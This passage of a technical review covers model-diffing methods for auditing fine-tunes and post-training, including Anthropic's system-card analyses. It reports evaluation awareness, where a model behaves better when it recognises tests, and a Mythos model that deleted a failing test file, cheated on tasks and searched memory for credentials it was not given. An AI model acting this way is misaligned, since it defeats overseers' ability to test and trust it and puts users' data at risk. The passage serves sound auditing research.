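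A researcher who already knows what a model was fine-tuned on can easily see it in a list of words, so the team gave the evidence to a GPT-5-based agent that did not know. The agent received the word lists and two answers to each of the 20 prompts, one steered and one unsteered. It could then ask both models a limited number of questions before describing the fine-tune. A baseline agent received only ordinary answers and could ask up to 50 questions.

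A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, graded each description from 1 to 5 against the true objective. For false facts, a 2 required the right topic and higher grades required specific claims. The test covered 33 planted models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average difference | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the average difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
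| Baseline | 50 | 39% | 1% |

According to the paper's abstract, the advantage on specific details is more than thirtyfold. That ratio is sensitive to small changes in the baseline, since a baseline of 2 per cent instead of 1 would have halved it. The advantage on the broad topic is much more robust, but it does not hold for every kind of planted model. Baseline agents did very well on the secret-word models, whose outputs openly reveal the guessing game.

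The choice of grader made little difference, but the choice of agent may matter more for details than the averages suggest. In a single run, GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason before answering, scored 4 or more on 60 per cent of the planted models, twice the rate of the stronger agent with the same evidence.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues then made the task harder by subtracting the *base* model's activations, so that the difference included all of chat tuning as well as the planted facts. They tested five false facts on a Qwen and a Llama model, and the agent did about as well as before. Training on a single subject had affected the average difference more than all of chat tuning did. This is encouraging for an auditor looking for a narrow fine-tune added late to a chat model, but it also suggests that success on these tests may not carry over to diffing chat tuning itself.

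### Overfitting and mixed training data

The researchers explain the traces as a form of overfitting. If all 40,000 training documents concern cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ̄ with the original model's and left the rest alone:

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

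P keeps only the part of a vector along δ̄. If δ̄ points along the first entry, an original activation of (1, 3) and a fine-tuned activation of (5, 2) combine to give (1, 2).

On the fine-tuning documents, this edit worsened predictions in all three models tested, so the constant shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, it improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, as expected if the shift reflects overfitting. It made Gemma's predictions slightly worse, but replacing the activation along an unrelated direction did about as much harm. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations too much overall for the test to isolate one direction.

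If the trace comes from training on a single subject, more varied training data should weaken it. To test this, the team added ordinary web text to the 40,000 false-fact documents. Even 4,000 web samples reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000 web samples, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, steered answers were barely more similar to the fine-tuning data than unsteered answers were.

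However, the first 4,000 samples also made the Llama model less likely to treat the false facts as true, so part of the improvement may have come from a weaker fine-tune. This trade-off was milder in Qwen and Gemma. For emergent misalignment, mixing in unrelated conversations shrank the trace but did not remove it, and the models were still misaligned.

Mixing other data into fine-tuning does not reliably make a planted model's activations look more natural. In *How to train your model organism*, researchers scored how natural the activations looked in models that another team had taught false baking facts. The versions trained with other data mixed in scored 74.8 per cent, lower than the versions without it. The average activation difference in these models also decoded to words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient", so a separate group has now seen the same kind of trace.

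### How Delta-Crosscoder works

An average gives one vector per position, so it cannot separate two effects of the same fine-tune. A crosscoder could. But narrow changes are small and rarely appear in its training text, so shared latents fill nearly all the available slots. In March 2026, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Jiralerspong had also worked on the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

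The new design starts from BatchTopK and reserves 80 per cent of the dictionary for non-shared latents. These have their own limit on how many can be active, so they do not compete with shared latents. Unlike the reserved latents in the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, they have a direction in each model.

Training also includes a "delta loss", which penalises errors in the reconstructed difference between the two activations:

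L_Δ = ‖(h_tuned − h_original) − Σ f_i(x) (d_(i,tuned) − d_(i,original))‖²

The sum includes only the non-shared latents. Shared latents still help reconstruct each model's activation, but they cannot reduce this loss, so the non-shared latents have to account for what changed.

The third ingredient is the training text, and about a tenth of its 200 million tokens come from answers written by the two models. The original model answers 100,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and the researchers then run both models on all the answers. Text that the fine-tuned model wrote is more likely to contain what the fine-tune taught it, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the subject.

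Kassem and colleagues do not publish results with each ingredient removed in turn, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The delta loss has a weight of 0.005. If the crosscoder completely misses a change of length s and reconstructs the two activations as identical, the ordinary errors add up to at least s²/2. The delta loss adds 0.005s², which is at most 1 per cent more. Unless the code scales the two terms differently, that is a weak incentive to capture the change, and much of the improvement may come from the separate limit and the extra text. Kassem and colleagues do report, however, that smaller weights worked less well.

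### The comparison on 10 planted models

Kassem and colleagues compared their design with a crosscoder that has designated shared latents and with two BatchTopK crosscoders, which kept an average of 200 and 400 latents per token. Five of the planted models were versions of Llama, four of Qwen and one of Gemma. Sorting the published results by model family gives:

| Crosscoder | Recovered on Llama (of 5) | Recovered on Qwen and Gemma (of 5) | Total |
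|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| BatchTopK, k = 200 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| BatchTopK, k = 400 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The total for k = 200 follows the paper's list of recovered models; a later passage in the same paper puts it at 4.

Nearly all of Delta-Crosscoder's lead comes from the Llama models. Three Llama models and three Qwen models were fine-tuned on the same three kinds of bad advice. Every method recovered the behaviour in all three Qwen models, but only Delta-Crosscoder recovered it in any of the Llama models. The 10 results are therefore not independent, and a single difficulty with Llama could account for most of the gap. Both false-fact models were also versions of Llama, so it is unclear from the table whether false facts are harder to find or Llama is harder to diff.

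For Delta-Crosscoder, the researchers ranked the non-shared latents by the relative lengths of their two directions and examined the top three. They steered with each and read the passages on which it fired most. A planted model counted as recovered if both checks tied a latent to the planted behaviour. The paper sets no numerical threshold and mentions no outside or blinded judge, so the counts appear to rest on the researchers' own judgement.

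Some of the 10 recoveries were much clearer than others, though all count equally towards the total. In the false-fact models, turning up one latent made them mention the Kansas abortion vote or oven temperatures in answer to unrelated questions. Turning up the latent in the original model also made it endorse the 450°F claim, which it otherwise rejected. In the model trained to prefer cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In the original model, the same latent produced text expressing affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. In the secret-word model, steering produced riddles but never the word "gold", which appeared only in the passages that activated the latent.

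Kassem and colleagues describe the other methods' failures as "false positives", at rates of 40 and 60 per cent, but these are false negatives, so the comparison measures sensitivity. On specificity, they report that usually only the top latent of the three affected the behaviour. Even so, a list of three latents is far shorter than any list auditors got from the earlier crosscoders.

The ranking worked even though the latents it picked out had two directions of nearly equal length. The paper's score is one direction's length divided by the sum of both, so equal lengths give 0.5. In a run on the Kansas model, the most extreme latent scored 52.5 (evidently a percentage), which the researchers call comparable to their other runs. Its longer direction was only about 11 per cent longer than the other. By the relative norm difference it would score 0.55, well inside the range for shared latents.

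When the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama, the highest score was 0.506, which differed by only two percentage points from the score with a planted change. Counting latents above the 0.9 cut-off would have given zero for the Kansas model, as it did for BatchTopK on the medical and reasoning pairs.

The paper also compares Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. GPT-5.2 was given two steered answers and the five passages that most activated a latent, but not the subject, and had to infer the purpose of the fine-tune. Delta-Crosscoder's grades matched the lens's on false facts and emergent misalignment. Both methods got the maximum grade on the secret word, but Delta-Crosscoder scored lower on subliminal learning.

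The two sets of grades come from different evaluations, so small differences mean little. By default, Delta-Crosscoder's training text includes the fine-tuning data where available, so some of the passages shown to GPT-5.2 may have come straight from that data, which the lens never uses. Kassem and colleagues retrained Delta-Crosscoder without the data in two settings, emergent misalignment and the Kansas vote, and found similar latents and steering effects, but the comparison with the lens does not separate out the effect of having the data.

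### Why the scores may not carry over to chat tuning

A narrow fine-tune shifts the model's activations in much the same direction on every text. If it shifted every activation by the same vector, the average difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations would be that vector, and decoding it would reveal the change.

Now suppose that chat tuning makes 10 separate changes, each a shift of length 2 on a different tenth of the tokens, and all at right angles to one another. Each change contributes a length of 0.2 to the average shift over all tokens, so the average has length √(10 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.63 and a cosine similarity of about 0.32 with any single change. Decoding it would give a mix of 10 subjects. A sparse dictionary could still learn a latent for each change, because the changes occur on different tokens.

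Minder, Slocum and colleagues applied their lens to three pairs of base and chat models, two from Llama and one from Qwen, and found no clear trace of chat tuning. The one exception was a position in Qwen where seven Chinese phrases, such as "on the basis of", counted as relevant. They judged relevance against a public chat dataset because they did not have the developers' training data.

The lens may also have been applied to the wrong tokens. It uses activations from the first few tokens of web text, but much of the difference between Gemma's two versions passes through the control tokens around the assistant's turn.

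Three image-reading models fall between the two extremes. Their developers had tuned them on biomedical, food and satellite images, which cover a broader range than 40,000 documents about cake. The traces almost disappeared, but an agent that saw them and asked no questions still clearly beat the best baseline.

The method that identified the topic of 91 per cent of narrow fine-tunes found almost nothing in chat tuning, where crosscoders and diff-SAEs had found latents for refusals, false premises and missing information. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder found mostly credible chat-only latents when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with its chat version, but when Kassem and colleagues tested BatchTopK on three misaligned fine-tunes of that same chat model, it recovered none of them. The two teams used different dictionary sizes and training text, so the sparsity rule alone may not explain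 the difference. Still, a ranking of methods on narrow fine-tunes could be reversed on chat tuning.

Delta-Crosscoder's score is hard to extend to ordinary chat tuning because it relies on reading only three latents. Three are enough when a fine-tune has one main effect, but in Gemma's chat tuning, refusal alone involved more than three. The paper also doesn't test the method on an ordinary base and chat pair.

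### Planting a behaviour inside broad training

One way to narrow the gap between test fine-tunes and real chat tuning is to plant a known behaviour during realistic post-training. Szablewski and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 1B, a small model with fully public training data. In one of its post-training stages, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They altered some of these pairs to favour a quirk, then reran the stage. The quirk was a set of false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The model learned the quirk alongside everything else that stage teaches.

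For comparison, they planted the same quirks with six of the usual methods, which train a finished model. They adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed a given quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's, because a version with a stronger quirk might look easier to read for that reason alone. They also made "distilled" versions by training a clean model of a different family on answers from a model with a planted quirk.

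They then tried four tools, including steering with average activation differences and the logit lens. For most combinations of quirk and tool, some versions were much easier to read than others. The integrated versions were often among the hardest to read, and the distilled ones were generally even harder. Otherwise, no training method was consistently easy or hard across quirks, tools and model families.

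The tools also did substantially worse overall than earlier work had suggested. This result is a partial check on the Activation Difference Lens by a different team, and suggests that some of the lens's success came from how the planted models were made. Szablewski and colleagues collected their differences from chat data instead of the openings of web pages, so this is not an exact replication.

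They also tried sparse autoencoders, but got so little valid signal that they left them out of the main results. They did not test a crosscoder, so it is an open question whether Delta-Crosscoder would still recover a quirk from integrated or distilled training. The released models could be used to answer this.

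## Diffing production post-training without a known answer

A released model has no planted behaviour to check a diff against, so researchers test the diff indirectly. They suppress the latents they found and look for a matching change in the model's answers, repeat the diff on text where they expect no change, or try a second method.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic's safety report for that model, contains a diff with all of these checks. Anthropic trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved during post-training. It then ran this SAE on an early snapshot and on the final model, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. Anthropic did not use a crosscoder for this diff, although Lindsey and colleagues had tried an L1 crosscoder on Claude 3 Sonnet.

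This method never labels a latent as exclusive to one model, so Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling do not arise. But it assumes that each latent means the same thing in both snapshots. Anthropic checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots. This shows that the dictionary as a whole still fitted, but individual latents could have changed meaning.

### Which latents grew

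Anthropic was investigating evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote in its answers that a scenario looked like a test, more often than earlier snapshots did. If the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, its test results make it look safer than it is.

The researchers used eight sets of prompts. Four tempt the model to misbehave: artificial "honeypot" scenarios, a blackmail suite, research sabotage and financial crimes. Two others cover opinions and sycophancy, and the last two, random pretraining documents and generic chat questions, serve mainly as controls. On each set, the researchers averaged every latent's strength over all tokens and ranked the latents by how much that average had risen. These are the ranks of five latents in the top 10 for the tempting prompts:

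| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual role-play | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

One of these latents has the index 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably held more than a million latents, and a place in the top 10 is unlikely to be an accident. But the four latents that Anthropic connected with evaluation awareness fill only 10 of the 40 places. Most of the others concern things like JSON punctuation, document formatting and JavaScript. The sexual role-play latent rose more than any other on financial crimes, but Anthropic did not include it in the suppression tests. The researchers already knew that the model was mentioning tests more often, so the evaluation latents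 were easy to pick out. An auditor who didn't know this might have followed up different ones.

The controls rule out a general rise on all text, because latents hardly changed on the pretraining documents. Many latents changed a lot on chat questions, but they mostly represented the format of a conversation. Neither control resembles the long prompts full of emails and tools that Anthropic used to tempt the model. The controls therefore could not show whether post-training had made the "fake content" latent stronger on every prompt of that kind, including ordinary office work.

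For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise there cannot come from the model's own remarks about being tested. However, these scenarios closely resemble ones Anthropic used in training. The model may have become better at recognising that style, in which case the rise could be smaller on unfamiliar tests.

Some latents also became less active. On the tempting prompts, these included one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's alignment really improved.

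### A second method without a dictionary

Anthropic also compared the models' next-token predictions directly, using logit diff amplification, a technique that exaggerates whatever changed between two models. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities. The amplified model samples its words from:

logits_amplified = logits_new + α (logits_new − logits_old)

With α = 0, this is the new model. Suppose an answer can continue in two ways at some point, and one of them calls the scenario a test. If the odds of that continuation are 1 to 100 in the old model and 1 to 10 in the new one, they become even with α = 1. A tendency that rarely shows in ordinary answers can therefore show up in a small sample.

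On the honeypots, amplification made the model call the scenario a test more frequently, and often earlier in its answer. Amplification doesn't use an SAE, so its agreement with the SAE result makes it unlikely that the growth in evaluation awareness was an artifact of the SAE. But both methods used the same artificial scenarios, so their agreement doesn't show how the model behaves on realistic ones.

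Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes offered "a reality check" to users who had their facts wrong. This is again consistent with the SAE results, which showed a rise in latents for factual explanation on sycophancy prompts.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the latents

To test whether the latents affected behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Four were the evaluation latents from the diff. Six were other SAE latents, for ideas such as fantasy or living in a simulation. The remaining four were differences in activation between paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

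| Test | Mentions of a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate under suppression | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | not given |

On the honeypots, every direction reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but most produced misaligned actions in 5 per cent of cases or fewer. Some produced none, and the worst result was 8–9 per cent.

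Strong steering can damage a model's reasoning, so Anthropic also steered away from 10 random SAE latents at the same strength. This reduced mentions of a test by less and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that general damage doesn't explain the results for the SAE latents. The evidence is weaker for the directions from paired prompts, because Anthropic did not scale those to the same length.

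The random latents do not show what the suppressed directions represent. A direction might combine recognising a test with recognising wrongdoing, and suppressing it would then weaken both. Anthropic considers this unlikely but cannot rule it out. The "fake or suspicious content" latent is a possible example, because it promotes the word "fraud" as well as "fake", and several of the scenarios give the model a chance to falsify or delete records. The contrast between fictional and real scenarios does not mention wrongdoing. In separate, longer automated conversations, suppressing either this contrast or the "fake content" latent increased several kinds of misconduct. This agreement supports Anthropic's interpretation.

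Steering shows how changing a latent affects the model, but not how much the latent contributes in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore collected 1,000 unsteered honeypot answers. These came from the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests too often to leave enough answers that didn't. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the four latents predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. Their activations on the prompt alone predicted it even less well.

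Suppression also affected the earlier snapshot more than the final model, sometimes pushing its rate of misaligned actions above Claude Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement during post-training, but that the model had also improved in other ways. The finding changed how Anthropic interpreted its alignment tests, and the company called for more realistic ones. Its account does not describe any resulting change to the model or its release.

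### Later Claude models

Anthropic kept using interpretability in its release assessments. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card (February 2026), it lists SAE latents among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card (June 2026), it reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

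Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners for cyber defence, contains a less successful comparison between a pretrained model and its post-trained version. The researchers collected transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the misbehaviour, and had both models continue it. After post-training, cheating on tasks and acting beyond what the user wanted were more common, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common.

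They then looked for internal changes that would explain these differences and had trouble finding them. The effect of steering with a latent often changed during post-training, and it had no clear relationship to how much the latent's activation had risen or fallen. This is a problem for any diff that ranks latents by how much their activation rose, since a latent could become more active while its influence on behaviour shrinks or reverses.

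In some cases a plain text search worked better. The researchers searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour and found examples that had directly rewarded something very similar. Only a developer can run such a search, but it takes little effort and identifies a cause that the developer can remove.

The diff doesn't appear to have affected a major decision here either. Anthropic restricted the model because of its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. SAE latents did lead to some changes in training, but through monitoring rather than diffing. The researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, flagged training transcripts where these were unusually active, and sometimes fixed the problems they found. This kind of monitoring checks a single model for faults that someone has already thought of.

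The Mythos work also shows that a single steering test can mislead. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Turning up a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model notice the danger and refuse, rather than search more. Turning the latent down also reduced the searching, because the model tried ordinary means instead. A researcher who tested only one direction could have misjudged the latent's role, so steering tests need several strengths in both directions.

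### The percentages in the SimPO study

Outside researchers can apply crosscoders to open models that have gone through realistic post-training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model further trained with SimPO, a method that uses human preferences between answers. It reports that SimPO increased instruction-following by 151.7 per cent and safety mechanisms by 32.8 per cent, and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5 per cent.

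The researchers trained one crosscoder on the base model and the chat model, and another on the base model and the SimPO model. They kept the latents that seemed absent from the base model, 113 for the chat model and 92 for the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus then described each latent from the documents that activated it most and sorted the descriptions into categories. The percentages compare each category's share of the chat model's 113 latents with its share of the SimPO model's 92. They do not measure how well either model follows instructions or detects hallucinations.

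The paper gives shares instead of counts, but the shares fit totals of 112 and 89 labelled latents. The counts behind the main claims are then:

| Category | Chat model (of 112) | SimPO model (of 89) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
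| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The number of safety latents rose by only one, from 18 to 19. Most of the 32.8 per cent increase in their share comes from the SimPO list being shorter. Had both models had 18 safety latents, the share would still have risen by 26 per cent. The changes in instruction-following and hallucination detection are also well within what chance would produce. If the six instruction-following latents had been distributed at random among the 201 in the two lists, at least four would have landed on the SimPO side about one time in four. At least four of the five hallucination latents would have landed on the chat side about as often. Across 30 categories, a few splits like these are almost certain to occur by chance.

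Boughorbel and colleagues guarded against false exclusive latents by using BatchTopK and the Latent Scaling test from Minder and colleagues. But they tested whether each latent was absent from the base model, while their claims are about the difference between the chat model and the SimPO model. Two separately trained crosscoders may split the same concept differently, so one could have two instruction-following latents where the other has four, even if the models were identical. Retraining the chat model's crosscoder with a different random seed would have shown how much the counts vary between training runs.

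They had also trained a crosscoder directly on the two tuned models, and it found no latent exclusive to either. They suggest that SimPO's changes are too subtle for this kind of diff, which is plausible given that the medical and reasoning pairs also showed no exclusive latents. But the only crosscoder trained on both tuned models therefore does not support the reported gains and losses.

To check the models' behaviour, the researchers used LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. SimPO raised Gemma's overall score by 20 points but its instruction-following score by only 12, even though that category had the largest reported increase in the latent analysis. The coding score rose by 19 points, although latents for code generation became less common. Scores for German and Chinese rose more than average, which fits the reported gain in linguistic capabilities.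 The researchers did not report steering with any of the latents, and acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what caused the differences in performance.

### Counting the behaviour directly

Some findings are easy to verify in a model's answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview. The paper's SAE method and its simpler language-model method both found that the preview used more tables. The researchers then counted directly and found tables in 0.7 per cent of the stable version's answers and 13.9 per cent of the preview's. LaTeX mathematical notation rose from 5.2 to 11.1 per cent.

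This count is as close to a known answer as any of these cases provides, because it depends on neither an SAE nor a language model's judgement. It confirms that the reported difference exists and shows how large it is. But the methods described the difference in different terms. The language model suggested that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table in plain text. A researcher who compared only the descriptions might have concluded that the methods disagreed.

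A simple program can recognise and count tables, but it cannot count deception or a willingness to help with sabotage in the same way. Some behaviours also occur only in situations that the test prompts do not include. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on the unsteered honeypots, so counting misaligned actions there would not have shown that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

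### What the checks miss

All these checks start with something a diff has already found, so they can expose false positives but reveal little about what the diff missed. Nobody has measured how many behaviours diffs miss in production post-training, but even on narrow planted fine-tunes, where researchers knew what to look for, the baseline crosscoders in *Delta-Crosscoder* missed at least four of the 10 behaviours.

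In the Mythos investigation, the SAE probably missed the model's representation of a grader. The model had broken an existing test while fixing some code, and it deleted the test file instead of fixing the problem. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences, and on about a tenth of the tokens these sentences described the model as thinking about how a grader would score it. The model never wrote about being graded, and the SAE showed no latent for graders. The tool can invent details, but Anthropic trusted it here because the idea came up so often. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept.

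If so, a diff based on that SAE could not have shown a change in the model's attention to graders, however large. For the same reason, Anthropic noted that although no latents for deception or secrecy stood out in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 diff, this did not conclusively rule out strategic deception.

Comparing the findings of two methods can give a rough idea of how much they missed. Suppose that each method finds 20 real differences, and 10 of them are the same. If the methods were independent, each would have found about half of all the differences. The total would then be about 40, of which the two methods together found 30 and missed about 10. In practice, two methods probably tend to miss the same subtle changes, which would make the number missed higher. A developer could also plant a harmless quirk during a copy of the real post-training run, as Szablewski and colleagues did with a small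 model, and see whether the diff finds it. That would measure sensitivity to one kind of change under realistic conditions, but it would require repeating an expensive stage of training.

### Limits in practice

The comparisons researchers can make depend on which models they can access. Anthropic could choose an early snapshot from partway through its own training run. Outsiders usually have only the released versions of an open model, and for a closed model such as Gemini they have only its answers. An outsider who compares a base model with a finished chat model sees the combined effect of every stage of post-training and cannot tell which stage caused a change.

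The choice of prompts matters just as much. Across the four tempting prompt sets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, three different latents ranked first, although the comparison was between the same two snapshots each time. The rankings will miss any change that none of the prompts brings out, so the researcher's expectations still influence what a search meant to be open-ended can find.

Researchers must also pick a layer. Anthropic used the middle layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview. Either diff would miss a change that is visible only at other depths. Covering more layers multiplies the compute and storage needed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. Each Llama 3.1 8B activation has 4,096 entries, so storing 100 million of them from one layer at two bytes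 per entry takes about 0.8 terabytes. Larger models have longer activations and need more compute per token.

Comparing every pair among five snapshots would require a developer to train 10 crosscoders, but a single SAE could serve for all the comparisons if it fits all five snapshots. The reduced training may be part of the SAE's appeal for a production audit, although it may have no latent for a concept that emerges after the snapshot it was trained on.

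Reviewing the results takes human time as well as computing. Reading the roughly 9,000 interpretable reserved latents from the diff between Llama and Qwen would take 750 hours at five minutes each, not counting any steering. Language models can do much of the sorting, but someone has to check their output. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of the ratings for their exclusivity scores by hand.

A developer who has confirmed a latent still has to work out what to fix. In its post on that work, Anthropic notes that the method cannot show whether a behaviour came from a deliberate training decision or arose unintentionally from the data. To find out, the developer needs the training records.
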